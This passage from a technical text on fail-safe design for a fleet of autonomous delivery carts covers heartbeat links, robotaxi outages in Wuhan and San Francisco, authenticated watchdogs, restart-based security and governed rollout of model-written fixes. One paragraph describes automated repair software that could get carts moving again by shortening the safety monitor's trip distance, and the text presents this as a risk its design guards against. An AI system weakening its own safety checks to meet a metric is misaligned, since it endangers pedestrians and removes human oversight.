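A stop order can't reach a cart that has lost its connection. With a *heartbeat link*, the monitor lets the cart continue only while regular messages from the operator's system keep arriving, so losing the connection stops the cart. The ten-minute driving permission described earlier is a heartbeat link with a long interval. Each message needs a signature to prevent forgery and a counter to prevent replays.

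The longer the monitor lets a cart run without contact, the farther the cart can travel. If the monitor acts after one second, the cart travels up to 3 metres before braking starts and stops within about 7. If the monitor waits ten minutes, the cart could travel 1.8 kilometres.

A short limit causes false stops. An underpass blocks every message for several seconds, so carts would stop in the same underpass every day. Independent losses would rarely cause a stop. If the system sends five messages a second and each has an independent 1% chance of getting lost, five in a row would disappear about once every 70 days across 1,000 carts.

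A heartbeat's most serious weakness is that anyone with a radio jammer can block it. Signatures don't help, because the monitor can't distinguish a jammed link from a failed server. A server failure would also stop all 1,000 carts at once. If each then needed a 15-minute visit, 20 attendants would take more than 12 hours to restart them.

How soon a device should stop after losing contact depends on what the person at the other end does. If a remote operator is steering, the device should stop within about a second because nobody is controlling it. The cart steers itself and its monitor works without the link, so it loses only remote help. After ten seconds without contact, it could refuse to start any new road crossing, and after ten minutes it could wait at the side of the pavement. When the link returns, it could carry on without a visit if it passes its own checks.

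### The Wuhan outage of March 2026

On the evening of March 31, 2026, robotaxis from the Chinese company Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. A traffic officer put the number at 100 or more (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026). Police reported no injuries, although videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the cars (Wang, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, 2026).

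Baidu had still not disclosed the cause of the outage in September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026). It may have been a city-wide heartbeat failure. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (数智研究社, 2026), a commentary on a Chinese news site, states that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a rule to stop where they were. Some were on ring roads, and one passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours. Analysts cited by TechNode (2026) suspected either the cloud link or the driving algorithms.

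The same analysts thought the designers of the safe stop might not have allowed for many cars using it at once. Drivers can get around one stopped car, but a hundred on a city's main roads can block the vehicles that would bring help. Designers should therefore check that each safe state is safe for the whole fleet as well as for one device.

Reuters' *Robotaxi Incident Prompts China to Recheck Smart Car Road Tests* (2026) reports that Beijing ordered local authorities to inspect their road tests after the incident. China resumed authorising robotaxis in July after a suspension of several months, according to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (2026). Apollo Go returned to outlying districts of Wuhan in August. A draft mandatory standard from June would require a car to handle an unstable link, or a failure of remote help, using only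 its own systems.

### Remote advice and the San Francisco blackout

A person can often answer a question in seconds that the planner cannot, such as whether the object ahead is a plastic bag. Robotaxi companies depend on such help to varying degrees. Staff at Waymo, an American robotaxi company, answer questions from its cars in unusual situations, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

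On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car asks a person to confirm that it may go and waits for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a surge of these requests created a backlog and some waiting cars added to the congestion.

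Waymo (2026) gave a California regulator a more detailed account. Some signals failed as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, the requests began to far exceed their usual volume, and the company suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and over 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. The count includes stops in ordinary traffic jams as well as at dark signals.

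SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, says over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it appears to have counted each stop as a separate car. According to its summary of a later city hearing, staff or emergency crews had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

The blackout may also have interrupted the link. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the blackout knocked out mobile networks, and a Waymo statement quoted by LightSource partly blamed local connectivity for the delays. Waymo's filing mentions only the volume of requests. If both explanations are right, this was a common-cause failure, because the same power cut led to the requests and made them harder to answer.

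Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. A rough calculation for the cart fleet supports the idea that a car can work as designed while the service around it breaks down. Suppose that each of 1,000 carts normally asks a question after every 100 minutes of driving, and that an operator needs 30 seconds to answer. The fleet then asks about ten questions a minute, and ten operators can answer twenty. Now a blackout makes 300 of the carts ask after every five minutes of driving. The queue grows until so many carts are waiting that few are left to ask anything:

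| Arrangement during the blackout | Time to get an answer | Carts waiting at any moment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten operators | 16 minutes | 330 |
| Twenty operators | 4 minutes | 160 |
| Ten operators, but the 300 carts ask only every 20 minutes | Under 3 minutes | 55 |

In the first case, about 100 of the waiting carts are outside the blacked-out area and are delayed because they share operators with the carts inside it. Reducing the number of requests helps more than doubling the staff. Waymo's changes take this approach. It can now mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send requests less often, and a sudden rise in requests triggers an internal alert.

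The order in which operators answer also matters. Stanford CIS, a centre for law and technology, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. A system that handles each car separately would make that difficult. The cart's operators should answer carts in a road or doorway before those on an open pavement. Better still, the cart should ask before it starts to cross, while waiting is harmless, and turn back or choose another route if no answer comes.

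Missy Cummings, an engineering professor quoted by Insurance Journal, thinks the blackout shows a need to regulate remote assistance. Waymo told the regulator that the blackout raised no safety issue for the new rules to address. At the city hearing, the company declined to disclose the ratio of remote operators to cars, so outsiders can't repeat the queue calculation with real figures. A regulator would need that ratio to judge how the service would cope with an earthquake.

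### Updates, and the cost of leaving a device unpatched

Isolating a device from the network keeps out intruders, but also corrections. Suppose engineers discover that the cart's monitor misses 11% of dangers instead of 1%. With eight dangerous planner failures a day across the fleet, as before, the monitor would miss 0.88 a day instead of 0.08. The number of extra missed dangers depends on how quickly the correction reaches the carts, assuming that it reaches them at a steady rate:

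| How the correction arrives | Time to reach every cart | Extra missed dangers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Over the network | One day | 0.4 |
| Five technicians, 15 minutes per cart | Just over six days | 2.5 |
| At each cart's yearly service | One year | 146 |

Fast updates are also risky because a bad one reaches every cart within a day. An update that disabled the distance check on all 1,000 carts would let through eight dangers a day. If the designers tried the update on ten carts first, those ten would meet only one danger every 12 or 13 days, and an ordinary test with an object in front of the sensor would probably reveal the mistake before then.

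*Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), a guide from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and several partners, deals with the same problem in factories and power stations. *Operational technology* means the computers that control physical equipment, and *zero trust* means checking every request for access instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network. Because many of these machines run for decades and can't stop for frequent updates, the guide recommends patching them during planned maintenance unless the danger of attack is unusually high. It recommends updating devices at the edge of the network more often. When a patch has to wait, operators should restrict the vulnerable machine's connections and watch it more closely.

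On the cart, this suggests updating different parts on different schedules. The chip that handles the network link is the most exposed, so it should get updates most often. The planner can also receive signed updates over the network, a few carts at a time. The monitor's program is small and rarely changes, so a technician with the key can update it.

A monitor with a known flaw stays in use for a week or so until a technician fixes it. During that time, the designers can let it accept a message that only makes it stricter. For example, the manufacturer could order every cart to stay below 1.5 m/s, and lift the limit on each cart when the technician has finished. An intruder who forged this message could only slow the deliveries.

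### Diagnosis and fleet-wide alarms

Engineers can learn why a cart stopped without sending it anything, because the monitor can report over the one-way link. If each scan takes 2 kilobytes, a record of the 30 seconds before a trip takes 600 kilobytes. The fleet's 584 daily trips then add up to about 350 megabytes, which is small enough for the monitor to send the full record every time. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from agencies in seven countries, also favors systems that push data out without allowing lasting access from outside.

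The drawback is that if engineers need a measurement that the designers left out of the record, somebody has to visit the cart. The collected records also need protection, since the guidance warns that attackers can use centralised operating data to plan more precise damage. For example, an intruder could learn from records of missed detections which people the monitor fails to notice.

Alarms pass information between devices, so the first cart to find a pavement closed for building work could keep the other 999 away. The company can also stop one activity across the whole fleet while other activities continue. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that in November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into a freeway construction zone, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic.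 California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo suspended commercial freeway rides in every market but continued to operate on city streets.

If an alarm stopped every cart immediately, one mistaken report would cause a repeat of the Wuhan incident. Alarms should therefore close areas or lower speed limits, take effect without stranding a cart halfway across a road, and expire unless someone renews them. One cart's report could be enough to close a short stretch of pavement, but a person should approve any alarm that affects a whole district, because an intruder may control the cart that raised it.

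### Should the safety system be separate or integrated?

Engineers in process industries have long argued about how closely to connect a plant's safety system with its ordinary controls. Some want to keep the two physically separate, because shared parts can fail together and intruders can cross a shared network, as they did in the TRITON attack. Others prefer to put both systems on one network in separate partitions and maintain them with the same tools. They argue that this gives engineers fewer custom-built connections to look after, a single record of events in the right order, and less reason to postpone updates. They also argue that an air gap, meaning no network connection at all, encourages workarounds such as memory sticks and unofficial modems.

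Commercial interests divide the same way. HIMA, which specialises in safety controllers, promotes independent safety systems, while ABB and Emerson sell safety controllers that fit into their own plant-control systems. Network security companies also have an interest in how plants connect. Cisco, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks, Darktrace and Nozomi Networks contributed to the guidance on AI, as did the oil company BP, which runs such plants. A plant owner therefore has reason to ask for failure and maintenance records from both independent and integrated installations, although these interests don't make the arguments wrong.

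The zero-trust guide supports part of each case. It advises against buying equipment whose security depends on an air gap, because people can bridge the gap, and it identifies removable drives as a significant route for attackers. It also notes that staff may set up unofficial systems if approved access takes too long. But it recommends separating control systems from safety systems, and that each zone of a plant be able to keep working without outside networks.

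CISA also warns in the guide that suddenly cutting a plant's connections during an attack may interrupt a process that relies on them and cause an accident. The agency therefore tells operators to work out beforehand which functions can continue in isolation, and for how long. It treats emergency access as essential, with documented procedures and accounts that expire quickly.

The best arguments for integration concern maintenance and records, and those for separation concern the decision to stop, so the cart can combine the two. Its monitor keeps its own processor, sensors and brake line, and sends its records over the one-way link to the same database as the planner's. A well-kept laptop and an easy update procedure matter as much as the key, because somebody will eventually leave the key in the cart if an update takes a technician half a day of paperwork.

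### Shut-off by the manufacturer

A manufacturer that discovers a dangerous flaw can protect people by disabling every affected device at once, and it can make a stolen device useless. But anyone who controls the manufacturer's systems, whether an intruder, an employee or a government, can use the same command to disable the whole fleet. According to the guidance on AI, a supplier based abroad answers to foreign laws and may have to follow instructions that go against its customers' interests.

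A manufacturer that can change the planner's software over the network can stop the device even without a shut-off command, so owners should count every update channel as a possible shut-off. Driving permissions also make owners depend on the manufacturer, though less visibly. If only the manufacturer can sign the carts' ten-minute permissions, a bankruptcy or an unpaid bill would stop the fleet.

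Both CISA documents recommend limits on what suppliers can do remotely. Owners should ask whether a product works without constant access to the supplier's cloud, insist on controlling when its AI features are on, and authorise and supervise the supplier's connections. Many owners open these connections only for a set maintenance period. These measures suit planned work, but they would delay an urgent shut-off if the owner was slow to approve it.

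The cart's manufacturer could be allowed to lower the speed limit immediately and block new trips. A cart already under way would continue at low speed to the nearest approved exit state. The command should require signatures from two people, and the owner should hold the keys for ordinary driving permissions. The owner would also need a way to reverse a mistaken shut-off, perhaps by using a technician's key on each cart. This is slow, but it would leave the final decision to somebody who can inspect the cart.

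### What the guidance says about AI in safety decisions

The joint guidance states that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because it may be too unreliable for critical decisions and can invent plausible but false information. The guidance also recommends that operators provide fail-safes that return an AI-run process to traditional automation or manual control, and set the performance limits that trigger the switch. This is close to the Simplex arrangement, with conventional automation or a person as the fallback.

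The guidance doesn't rule out all machine learning near the equipment. Its examples include small predictive models that run on local controllers and help keep a process in a known safe state. A monitor like the one that flags unfamiliar scenes could therefore fit the guidance, provided it can only slow or stop the cart.

CISA and its partners also want a person involved when AI actively controls equipment, but that is harder with vehicles. A person can take several minutes to approve a new pump setting, while a cart at full speed has about two seconds to stop. The San Francisco blackout also showed what can happen when hundreds of vehicles need approval at once. The guidance is voluntary and covers critical infrastructure, so it doesn't bind a company that runs delivery robots. Its underlying rule still suits the cart, because the safety function should keep working when both the AI and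 the connection have failed.

### Which functions may use the network

| Function | Where it belongs | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tripping for an obstacle | Must be local | No waiting for any outside answer |
| Reaching a safe state after losing the link | Must be local | Finish a crossing before waiting |
| Lengthening or shortening the normal trip distance | Must be local | A technician's key and a signed change |
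| Updating the monitor | Must be local | A technician's key and a signed program |
| Trip records and diagnosis | May be one-way, outward | Protect the collected records |
| Stop orders, speed limits and closed areas | May be remote | They can only make the cart more cautious |
| Driving permission | May be remote | The owner signs it, and its expiry leads to an approved exit state |
| Advice on a single slow pass | May be remote | The monitor enforces 0.5 m/s |
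| Updating the planner and its maps | May be remote | Signed, and on a few carts first |
| Shut-off by the manufacturer | May be remote | Two signatures, no stop in the middle of a road, and a way for the owner to reverse it |

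## Repairing and restarting the device without trusting the failed software

After a trip, the cart is stopped with its brakes on, but the software that caused the trip is still installed. The planner should not control its own repair. If a fault has corrupted it, its health reports may be wrong too, and an intruder who controls it can ignore a command to reinstall it. Whatever starts the repair and checks the result must therefore be outside the planner, as the monitor is.

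Repairs differ in how much of the device they change:

| Repair | What it can fix | What it leaves in place | What evidence it destroys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retry the action | A lost message, a slipping wheel | Any lasting fault | Almost none |
| Restart the software | A frozen program, corrupted working memory, malware that exists only in memory | Design defects, and anything saved to disk | The contents of working memory |
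| Reload a known-good copy | Damaged or altered program files | Defects in the copy, and altered software in other chips | Saved files, including an intruder's traces |
| Reconfigure around a broken part | The loss of a sensor or motor that has a substitute | The broken part, and a smaller safety margin | The conditions in which the fault appeared |
| Generate new code or behaviour | A design defect | Whatever the new version gets wrong | The old behaviour, unless someone keeps a copy |

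Smaller repairs are quicker and destroy less evidence, so the cart should usually try them first. If an intrusion is suspected, however, the working memory must be copied before any restart, as with the monitor's memory after an unexplained trip. Copying 32 gigabytes to a drive that writes 500 megabytes a second takes about a minute, and a parked cart can wait that long. A separate chip should make the copy, because a compromised planner could leave out evidence of the intrusion.

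### Reloading a known-good copy

Firmware is the low-level software stored in a device's chips. NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, which the US standards agency drafted in 2017, rest on three principles. Protection keeps out unauthorised changes, for example by accepting only authentic updates. Detection reveals when code or critical settings have become corrupted anyway. Recovery restores them, either after detection or when someone with authority orders it. The option to order a recovery matters because an intruder who works only in memory leaves the stored firmware intact, so checking that firmware won't reveal the intrusion.

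The guidelines cover more than the main processor, because a computer may contain tens or hundreds of small controllers with their own firmware. The cart has such controllers in its network chip, motor drive and cameras. An intruder who remains in the network chip after technicians reload the planner's disk can infect the planner again. The cart therefore needs a way to restore each chip that an intruder could use.

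The stored copy also becomes outdated. When NIST announced the final guidelines in 2018, it noted that a device's firmware may rarely or never receive an update. An intruder can't alter a copy in read-only memory, but every reload brings back any flaws discovered since the copy was made. A writable copy can be kept current, but an intruder might change it. One solution is to keep only a small start-up program in protected memory and have it check or fetch everything else.

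### A watchdog that only a server can satisfy

An ordinary watchdog timer is no obstacle to an intruder, who can keep sending the signal that prevents a reset. Xu, Huber and colleagues (2019), in *Dominance as a New Trusted Computing Primitive for the Internet of Things*, describe an *authenticated watchdog*, which resets the device unless a trusted server keeps granting it more time. Their system, CIDER, works like this:

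1. After a reset, a small start-up program runs before any other software that an intruder could have changed. It reads the device's secret key, derives the keys it needs from it, and then locks the secret until the next reset.
2. If the previous run left a firmware update in storage, the program checks the server's signature, installs the update and resets the device.
3. Otherwise, the program locks its own code against changes and looks for a *boot ticket*. This is a message signed by the server that approves the installed firmware and contains a random number the program generated at the previous start.
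4. If the ticket is valid, the program starts the watchdog, set to perhaps a day, and hands the device to the firmware.
5. If there is no valid ticket, the program starts the watchdog and runs a separate recovery program, which contacts the server. The server sends either a ticket or new firmware, and the device resets and returns to the first step.
6. While the firmware is running, it regularly asks the watchdog for a random number and sends it to the server with signed proof of which firmware the device started. If the server is satisfied, it signs a *deferral ticket* that grants a certain number of seconds. The watchdog checks the signature and the random number before it adds the time.
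7. If the administrators discover an intrusion, the server stops issuing tickets. The watchdog runs out, and the device restarts and installs the corrected firmware.

An intruder can't forge tickets, and discarding them only makes the reset happen sooner. An intruder who already holds a boot ticket can survive one more reset.

The start-up program and the firmware never run at the same time, so CIDER does not need a processor that can keep two running programs apart. Xu and colleagues built the watchdog from a separate controller chip costing less than $3. It needed 200 lines of code, plus 3,600 for a cryptographic library that its developers had formally verified. The team tested the system on three boards and measured how long each took to start:

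| Kind of start | $240 board | $35 board | $15 board |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without CIDER | 0.98 s | 1.25 s | 0.01 s |
| With a boot ticket | 1.25 s | 1.73 s | 4.35 s |
| Without a boot ticket | 6.42 s | 8.61 s | 17.5 s |
| With a small update to install | 15.6 s | 20.8 s | 30.2 s |

Fetching a deferral ticket every minute slowed the boards' other work by less than 1% on average.

These results show that the method has low overhead, but it doesn't detect intrusions. The signed proof identifies the firmware that the device started, and an intruder who breaks in later can keep forwarding valid tickets. Somebody has to notice the intrusion and write a fix, or the restarted device will have the same weakness.

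The method also depends on the network, and Xu and colleagues assume that an attacker cannot block it forever. For devices with useful work to do offline, they suggest a write-protected "safe mode" program, which could, for example, keep a lift running with its network connection off.

*Regaining Dominance in CIDER and Lazarus* (2024) disputes the claim that CIDER and its successor, Lazarus, can always recover a device. Attackers can make devices unavailable by interfering with the tickets, and an attack on a weakness in the trusted firmware could prevent recovery. The paper proposes a start-up mode that checks whether a network problem or an attack on the device caused the outage, and a minimal program that keeps the device usable in the meantime. Under a network attack, these additions raised availability from 1.66% with Lazarus to 99.95%, counting time in the minimal program as available.

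Resetting a cart while its wheels are turning could be dangerous. Cooperative firmware can use the expiry time to prepare for a reset, but compromised firmware won't. When the time expires, the monitor should have the fallback controller bring the cart to an approved exit state before allowing the reset. Expiry times should differ between carts so that a short server failure doesn't reset all 1,000 at once.

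### Restarting before an intruder can do damage

The authenticated watchdog might leave an intruder in control for a day. In *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, Abdi, Chen and colleagues (2017) look for a much shorter limit, based on how quickly the device can reach a dangerous state. For example, a room takes time to overheat even with every heater on. If the computer restarts from a clean copy of its software before that can happen, an intruder cannot do physical damage, even if nobody has detected the intrusion.

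Each cycle has four steps:

1. A separate timer restarts the computer, which loads its software from read-only memory.
2. The network and debugging connections stay closed while the fallback controller runs the device.
3. The computer calculates how long an intruder could have full control without putting the device beyond recovery. It subtracts the time a restart takes and sends the result to the timer, which accepts only one setting per cycle.
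4. The connections open, and the primary controller takes over until the next restart.

The next restart time, calculated in the third step, must meet two conditions. The device must stay in the allowed set until that restart is complete, whatever commands an intruder sends. The fallback controller must then be able to return the device to the safe set without letting it leave the allowed set. If the device is so close to danger that no restart time meets both conditions, the fallback controller keeps control and moves it to a safer state first.

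The limit can be tight for the cart. Suppose it had no separate monitor and was standing ten metres from a person when an intruder took over and accelerated it towards them at 1 m/s². After three seconds it would have travelled 4.5 metres and reached its full speed of 3 m/s. The fallback controller needs 3.9 metres to stop, which leaves 1.6 metres, or about half a second. The next restart would therefore have to finish within 3.5 seconds of the takeover. If restarting took 0.4 seconds, it would have to begin by 3.1 seconds. A computer that needed ten seconds to restart would require 29 metres of clear pavement, because the motors might keep following the intruder's last command throughout.

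### What the restart experiments found

Abdi and colleagues tested the method on a laboratory model helicopter with two rotors and three directions of movement, and on a simulated warehouse that had to stay between 20 and 30°C. The control board took 0.39 seconds to restart. The longest safe interval was 1.23 seconds for the helicopter and 6,235 seconds, or about an hour and three-quarters, for the warehouse.

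The team then attacked both systems. On the helicopter, one attack stopped the primary controller and another replaced its sensor readings with false ones. The most severe attack turned off the rotors as soon as the connections opened in each cycle. The helicopter never hit the surface below it in any of these attacks, but under the most severe one it spent nearly all its time restarting or recovering and made no progress along its planned path. In the warehouse test, the outside temperature was 45°C and the intruder turned on both heaters. The computer restarted before the room reached 30°C, and the fallback controller then cooled the room.

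Frequent restarts also reduce the primary controller's running time when nobody is attacking. Abdi, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Preserving Physical Safety Under Cyber Attacks*, calculated the share of time it would run, averaged over the states in which it could run at all. The share was 99.9% for the warehouse but only 51.2% for the helicopter. They then tried a second version that keeps the fallback controller in a protected part of the processor. Switching to it takes less than 12 microseconds, and the helicopter's share rose to 85.1%. But without a restart, an intruder remains in the unprotected part and can keep obstructing the device's work, so the team added random restarts, with a one-in-a-thousand chance in each cycle.

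A restart leaves the original weakness in place, so the same attack may work again. *YOLO*, a similar method, typically resets the system every few seconds and varies the software each time, so an attack that worked in one cycle may fail in the next. It was tested on a car's engine controller and a quadcopter's flight controller.

Restarting at fixed intervals, without calculating what is safe, can make an attack more likely to succeed. If each 20-second interval carries a 1% chance of damage, the total chance reaches 84% after an hour. Abdi and colleagues give an example in which attacks tend to succeed either soon after a start or several minutes later. Restarting every 20 seconds repeatedly exposes the device to the early danger, so for several minutes the total risk is higher than without restarts.

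The guarantee also holds only if the sensors report correctly, the stored copy is unaltered and the intruder has no physical access. Under those conditions, the method suits slow equipment such as heating, particularly when there is money for only one computer. The cart moves too quickly to benefit much. Its separate monitor checks the distance continuously, so the designers can limit restarts to times when the brakes are on.

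### What a restart costs a moving device

A parked cart comes to no physical harm if its planner takes a minute to restart. A drone whose motors stop for half a second falls about 1.2 metres and is then moving downwards at 4.9 m/s. If the rotors can slow it by 5 m/s every second, it falls another 2.4 metres before it stops. If the motors stop for two seconds, the drone falls about 58 metres in total. These figures ignore air resistance, which would slow the fall, but they also assume the drone stays level, and a real one would probably tip over.

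The drone's fallback controller therefore needs its own processor, so it can keep the drone level while the planner restarts. If the fallback controller has to restart in flight, a second copy must already be running.

The device also has to work out where it is after a restart. Position estimates saved before the restart may be wrong if the trouble began with false sensor readings. *Cyber-Physical System Checkpointing and Recovery* (2018) proposes saving the device's state regularly but allowing for the delay in detecting an attack. The device starts from an older, consistent state and calculates forward to the present. If the cart's detector needs up to five seconds to recognise a false position, the cart should discard the last five seconds of estimates, take the position before that, and add the movement its wheels have recorded since. At full speed the cart travels 15 metres in five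 seconds, so a 1% error in the wheel measurements would put its calculated position off by 15 centimetres.

Carrying over the planner's own data is riskier. Abdi and colleagues strongly advise against a design that needs data from compromised software after a restart, because the corruption could persist in that data. The cart can safely discard its planned route and ask for the delivery address again.

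### Spacecraft safe mode

Spacecraft engineers have used a similar sequence for decades, because nobody can visit a probe to restart it by hand. When a spacecraft detects a serious fault, it typically enters *safe mode*. It stops its scientific work, turns its solar panels towards the Sun if it has them, keeps its temperature within limits and listens for instructions. Engineers on the ground then study its data, work out a repair and return it to normal operation step by step.

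On July 4, 2015, ten days before NASA's New Horizons probe was due to fly past Pluto, its main computer had a problem while preparing for the flyby. The onboard autopilot switched to the backup computer, put the probe into safe mode and contacted Earth. Radio signals took about four and a half hours each way, so the probe had to make itself safe without help. Engineers traced the problem to a timing flaw in a sequence of commands, and the probe resumed its scientific work on July 7.

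For the few days of the flyby, the team changed the probe's response to a fault from stopping and waiting for instructions to trying to recover and continue its planned observations, because the probe could not fly past Pluto a second time. In the terms used for vehicles, this was a change from fail-safe to fail-operational.

Voyager 1 shows the value of diagnosing a fault before repairing it. In November 2023 the probe began sending unreadable data. Engineers obtained a copy of the affected computer's memory, compared it with an earlier copy and found that a chip holding a small part of the memory had failed. They could not replace the chip, so in April 2024 they put the lost code elsewhere in memory. No single free space was large enough, so they divided the code into pieces and corrected the references between them.

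Safe mode works well in space partly because a probe can often wait for days without endangering anyone. A cart can wait for an hour on a pavement but not on a road. Spacecraft teams also have many engineers for each machine, while the cart's owner has one attendant for dozens of carts. The cart therefore needs some automatic repairs, with limits on what they may do.

### Working around a broken part

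*TinyAC* (Kalka, Xue and colleagues, 2025) proposes a small program that lets a cheap device handle some faults by itself. In the paper's example, a smart camera checks its sensors for spikes, gaps and lost signals. If a sensor looks faulty, the program disables it and the camera switches, without restarting, to a simpler behaviour that its designers prepared.

The cart's planner could treat one of its cameras this way, but it must not be able to disable the monitor's range sensors. Attackers could also exploit automatic repair by making a healthy sensor look broken so that the device turns it off. If one of the monitor's two range sensors appears faulty, the cart should stop and wait for a technician.

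Damage to a leg or joint is harder to plan for because it can happen in so many ways. In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2015), Cully, Clune and colleagues let a six-legged robot find a new way of walking by trial and error. Before the damage, a simulation produced thousands of gaits and a predicted speed for each. The damaged robot tried the most promising gait, measured its actual speed, and revised the predictions for similar gaits. It repeated this until it found a gait nearly as fast as the best remaining prediction. The robot recovered a working gait in under two minutes without diagnosing what had broken.

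Some of those trials fail, which is acceptable for a small robot in a laboratory but not for a 400 kg cart among pedestrians. A cart should practise only in a closed yard, or within limits that the monitor enforces. Those limits may be out of date after damage. If the cart lost half its braking, from 1.5 to 0.75 m/s², it would need 6.9 metres to stop from full speed. The planner might learn to steer perfectly with the damaged wheel, but the monitor would still trip at 3.9 metres, and the cart would hit a standing person at 2.1 m/s. A brake test therefore has to come before any relearning, and if the result is below the figure the monitor assumes, the cart stays where it is.

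### Fixes written by models

None of these repairs would correct the planner's mistake about the dark coat. That takes new training or new code, and language models can now write much of the code. In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a US government competition that ended in August 2025, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in software and patched 43 of them. Models have become much better at programming since then. Kalka and colleagues describe a scale of autonomy for small devices. At the lowest level a language model helps designers, and at the highest it reprograms and troubleshoots devices remotely. They offer the scale as a direction for research and have not tested its higher levels.

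Writing a fix quickly is of limited use if nobody knows whether it breaks something else. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, studied this with a simulated robot that handles objects and receives new versions of its skills. Each new version has to pass four checks:

- Can the rest of the robot's software still call it correctly?
- Do the existing safety rules still constrain it?
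- Does it behave in unexpected or unsafe ways?
- Can the robot still stop it, or return to the previous version?

The new version first runs in an isolated test environment, or sandbox. It then runs in *shadow* beside the active version, and the system compares the two versions' choices but carries out only those of the active one. If the new version passes, it takes over under observation, and the robot can go back to the old version if its behaviour gets worse.

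Over six rounds of upgrades, repeated with 15 random starting points, installing every new version immediately gave a task success rate of 72.9%, but by the last round 60% of activations were unsafe. With the checks, the success rate was 67.4% and no activations were unsafe. Shadow running revealed 40% of the regressions that the sandbox tests missed. Returning to the old version worked in 79.8% of cases where behaviour drifted after activation.

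Removing the unsafe activations seems worth a loss of five or six percentage points in task success, although a simulated robot arm is a much simpler case than a cart on a pavement. Rollback is less reassuring, because it failed about one time in five. The cart must therefore be able to stop safely even when the return to the old planner fails.

Shadow running suits the cart fleet because the new planner doesn't control the carts, so all 1,000 can run it at the same time. If the designers want 95% confidence that the new planner makes a dangerous choice no more than once per 1,000 hours, they need about 3,000 hours without one. The whole fleet would provide that in about three working hours, whereas ten carts would need more than five weeks. But shadow running doesn't test how the planner responds to the results of its own steering, so the designers still need to let it steer a few carts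 before the rest.

Rollback also conflicts with the security rule against accepting older software. The server's boot tickets can resolve this conflict because each ticket approves a particular version at a particular time. For example, the manufacturer can approve a rollback to last week's planner while still refusing last year's.

### When the device may move again

An automatic repair system may change the planner, but it should be unable to change the monitor. Suppose the cart keeps stopping for a real hazard, and the manufacturer judges its repair software by how soon carts return to work. The quickest way to get the cart moving would be to shorten the monitor's trip distance, even though the hazard is still there. The monitor can restart itself from its protected memory while the brakes are on, because this doesn't change its program. Any change to the monitor requires a technician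 with the key.

A repaired planner should return with no more authority than it had before. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that evidence gathered for one configuration may not hold after a significant change, so even a planner with a long safety record must build a new one when its code changes. The monitor makes losing the old record tolerable because its checks never depended on it.

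The conditions for moving again can depend on the repair:

| Repair | Who may start it | What must happen before normal driving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retry | The planner | The monitor's usual check succeeds |
| Restart | The monitor, at most twice for the same fault | The records are safe, the brakes pass a test and the space around and under the cart is clear |
| Reload | The monitor or the owner | As for a restart, plus a signature check and a new driving permission |
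| Disabling one of the planner's sensors | The planner, from a list the designers have approved | The monitor applies a lower speed limit until a technician visits |
| New planner code | The manufacturer | Shadow running, then a trial on a few carts |

The cart could stay at or below 1.5 m/s for the first ten minutes after a restart or reload, so that it is moving slowly if a fault soon returns.

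The limit of two restarts comes from a rough calculation. Suppose 90% of the planner's faults are temporary and 10% are permanent, and that a temporary fault has a 5% chance of returning soon after a restart, while a permanent one always returns. If the fault returns after the first restart, the chance that it is permanent rises from 10% to 69%. If it also returns after the second, that chance rises to 98%, so a third restart would have only about a 2% chance of helping. Each new attempt to drive past the same person also adds a risk that the monitor will miss a danger.

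The monitor has to keep the count of restarts, because the planner would lose the count when it restarted and an intruder could reset it. The count should return to zero only after a full day's work without the fault, or after a technician has inspected the cart. If it were reset sooner, a planner that fails every hour could keep restarting indefinitely.

When the limit is reached, the cart stays parked and calls for help. Its spring brakes keep it safe even if the battery runs out before anyone arrives. A drone's fallback controller should begin the landing after the second failed restart, or earlier if the battery is low.

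## Testing the arrangement and judging it fit for use

Somebody notices when the cart's planner breaks down, because deliveries stop, but with a broken monitor the cart carries on as before until the planner makes a dangerous mistake. Isolation makes a broken monitor harder to discover because nobody can log in to check it. The monitor does send reports over the one-way link, but if its sensor has slipped out of alignment, it may keep reporting that all is well. Whoever assesses the cart therefore has to ask how its owner would discover a broken monitor, as well as how well a working one performs.

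### How often to test a monitor that rarely acts

Suppose the monitor develops hidden dangerous faults at a rate λ of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or one in about 57 years, and a technician runs a proof test every *T* hours. The chance of a fault in any one interval is about λ*T*. The fault is as likely to come early in the interval as late, so on average it leaves the monitor dead for half of it. The chance that the monitor is dead when a danger arises is therefore about

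λ × *T* / 2

For yearly tests this gives 2 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2, or 8.8 × 10⁻³.

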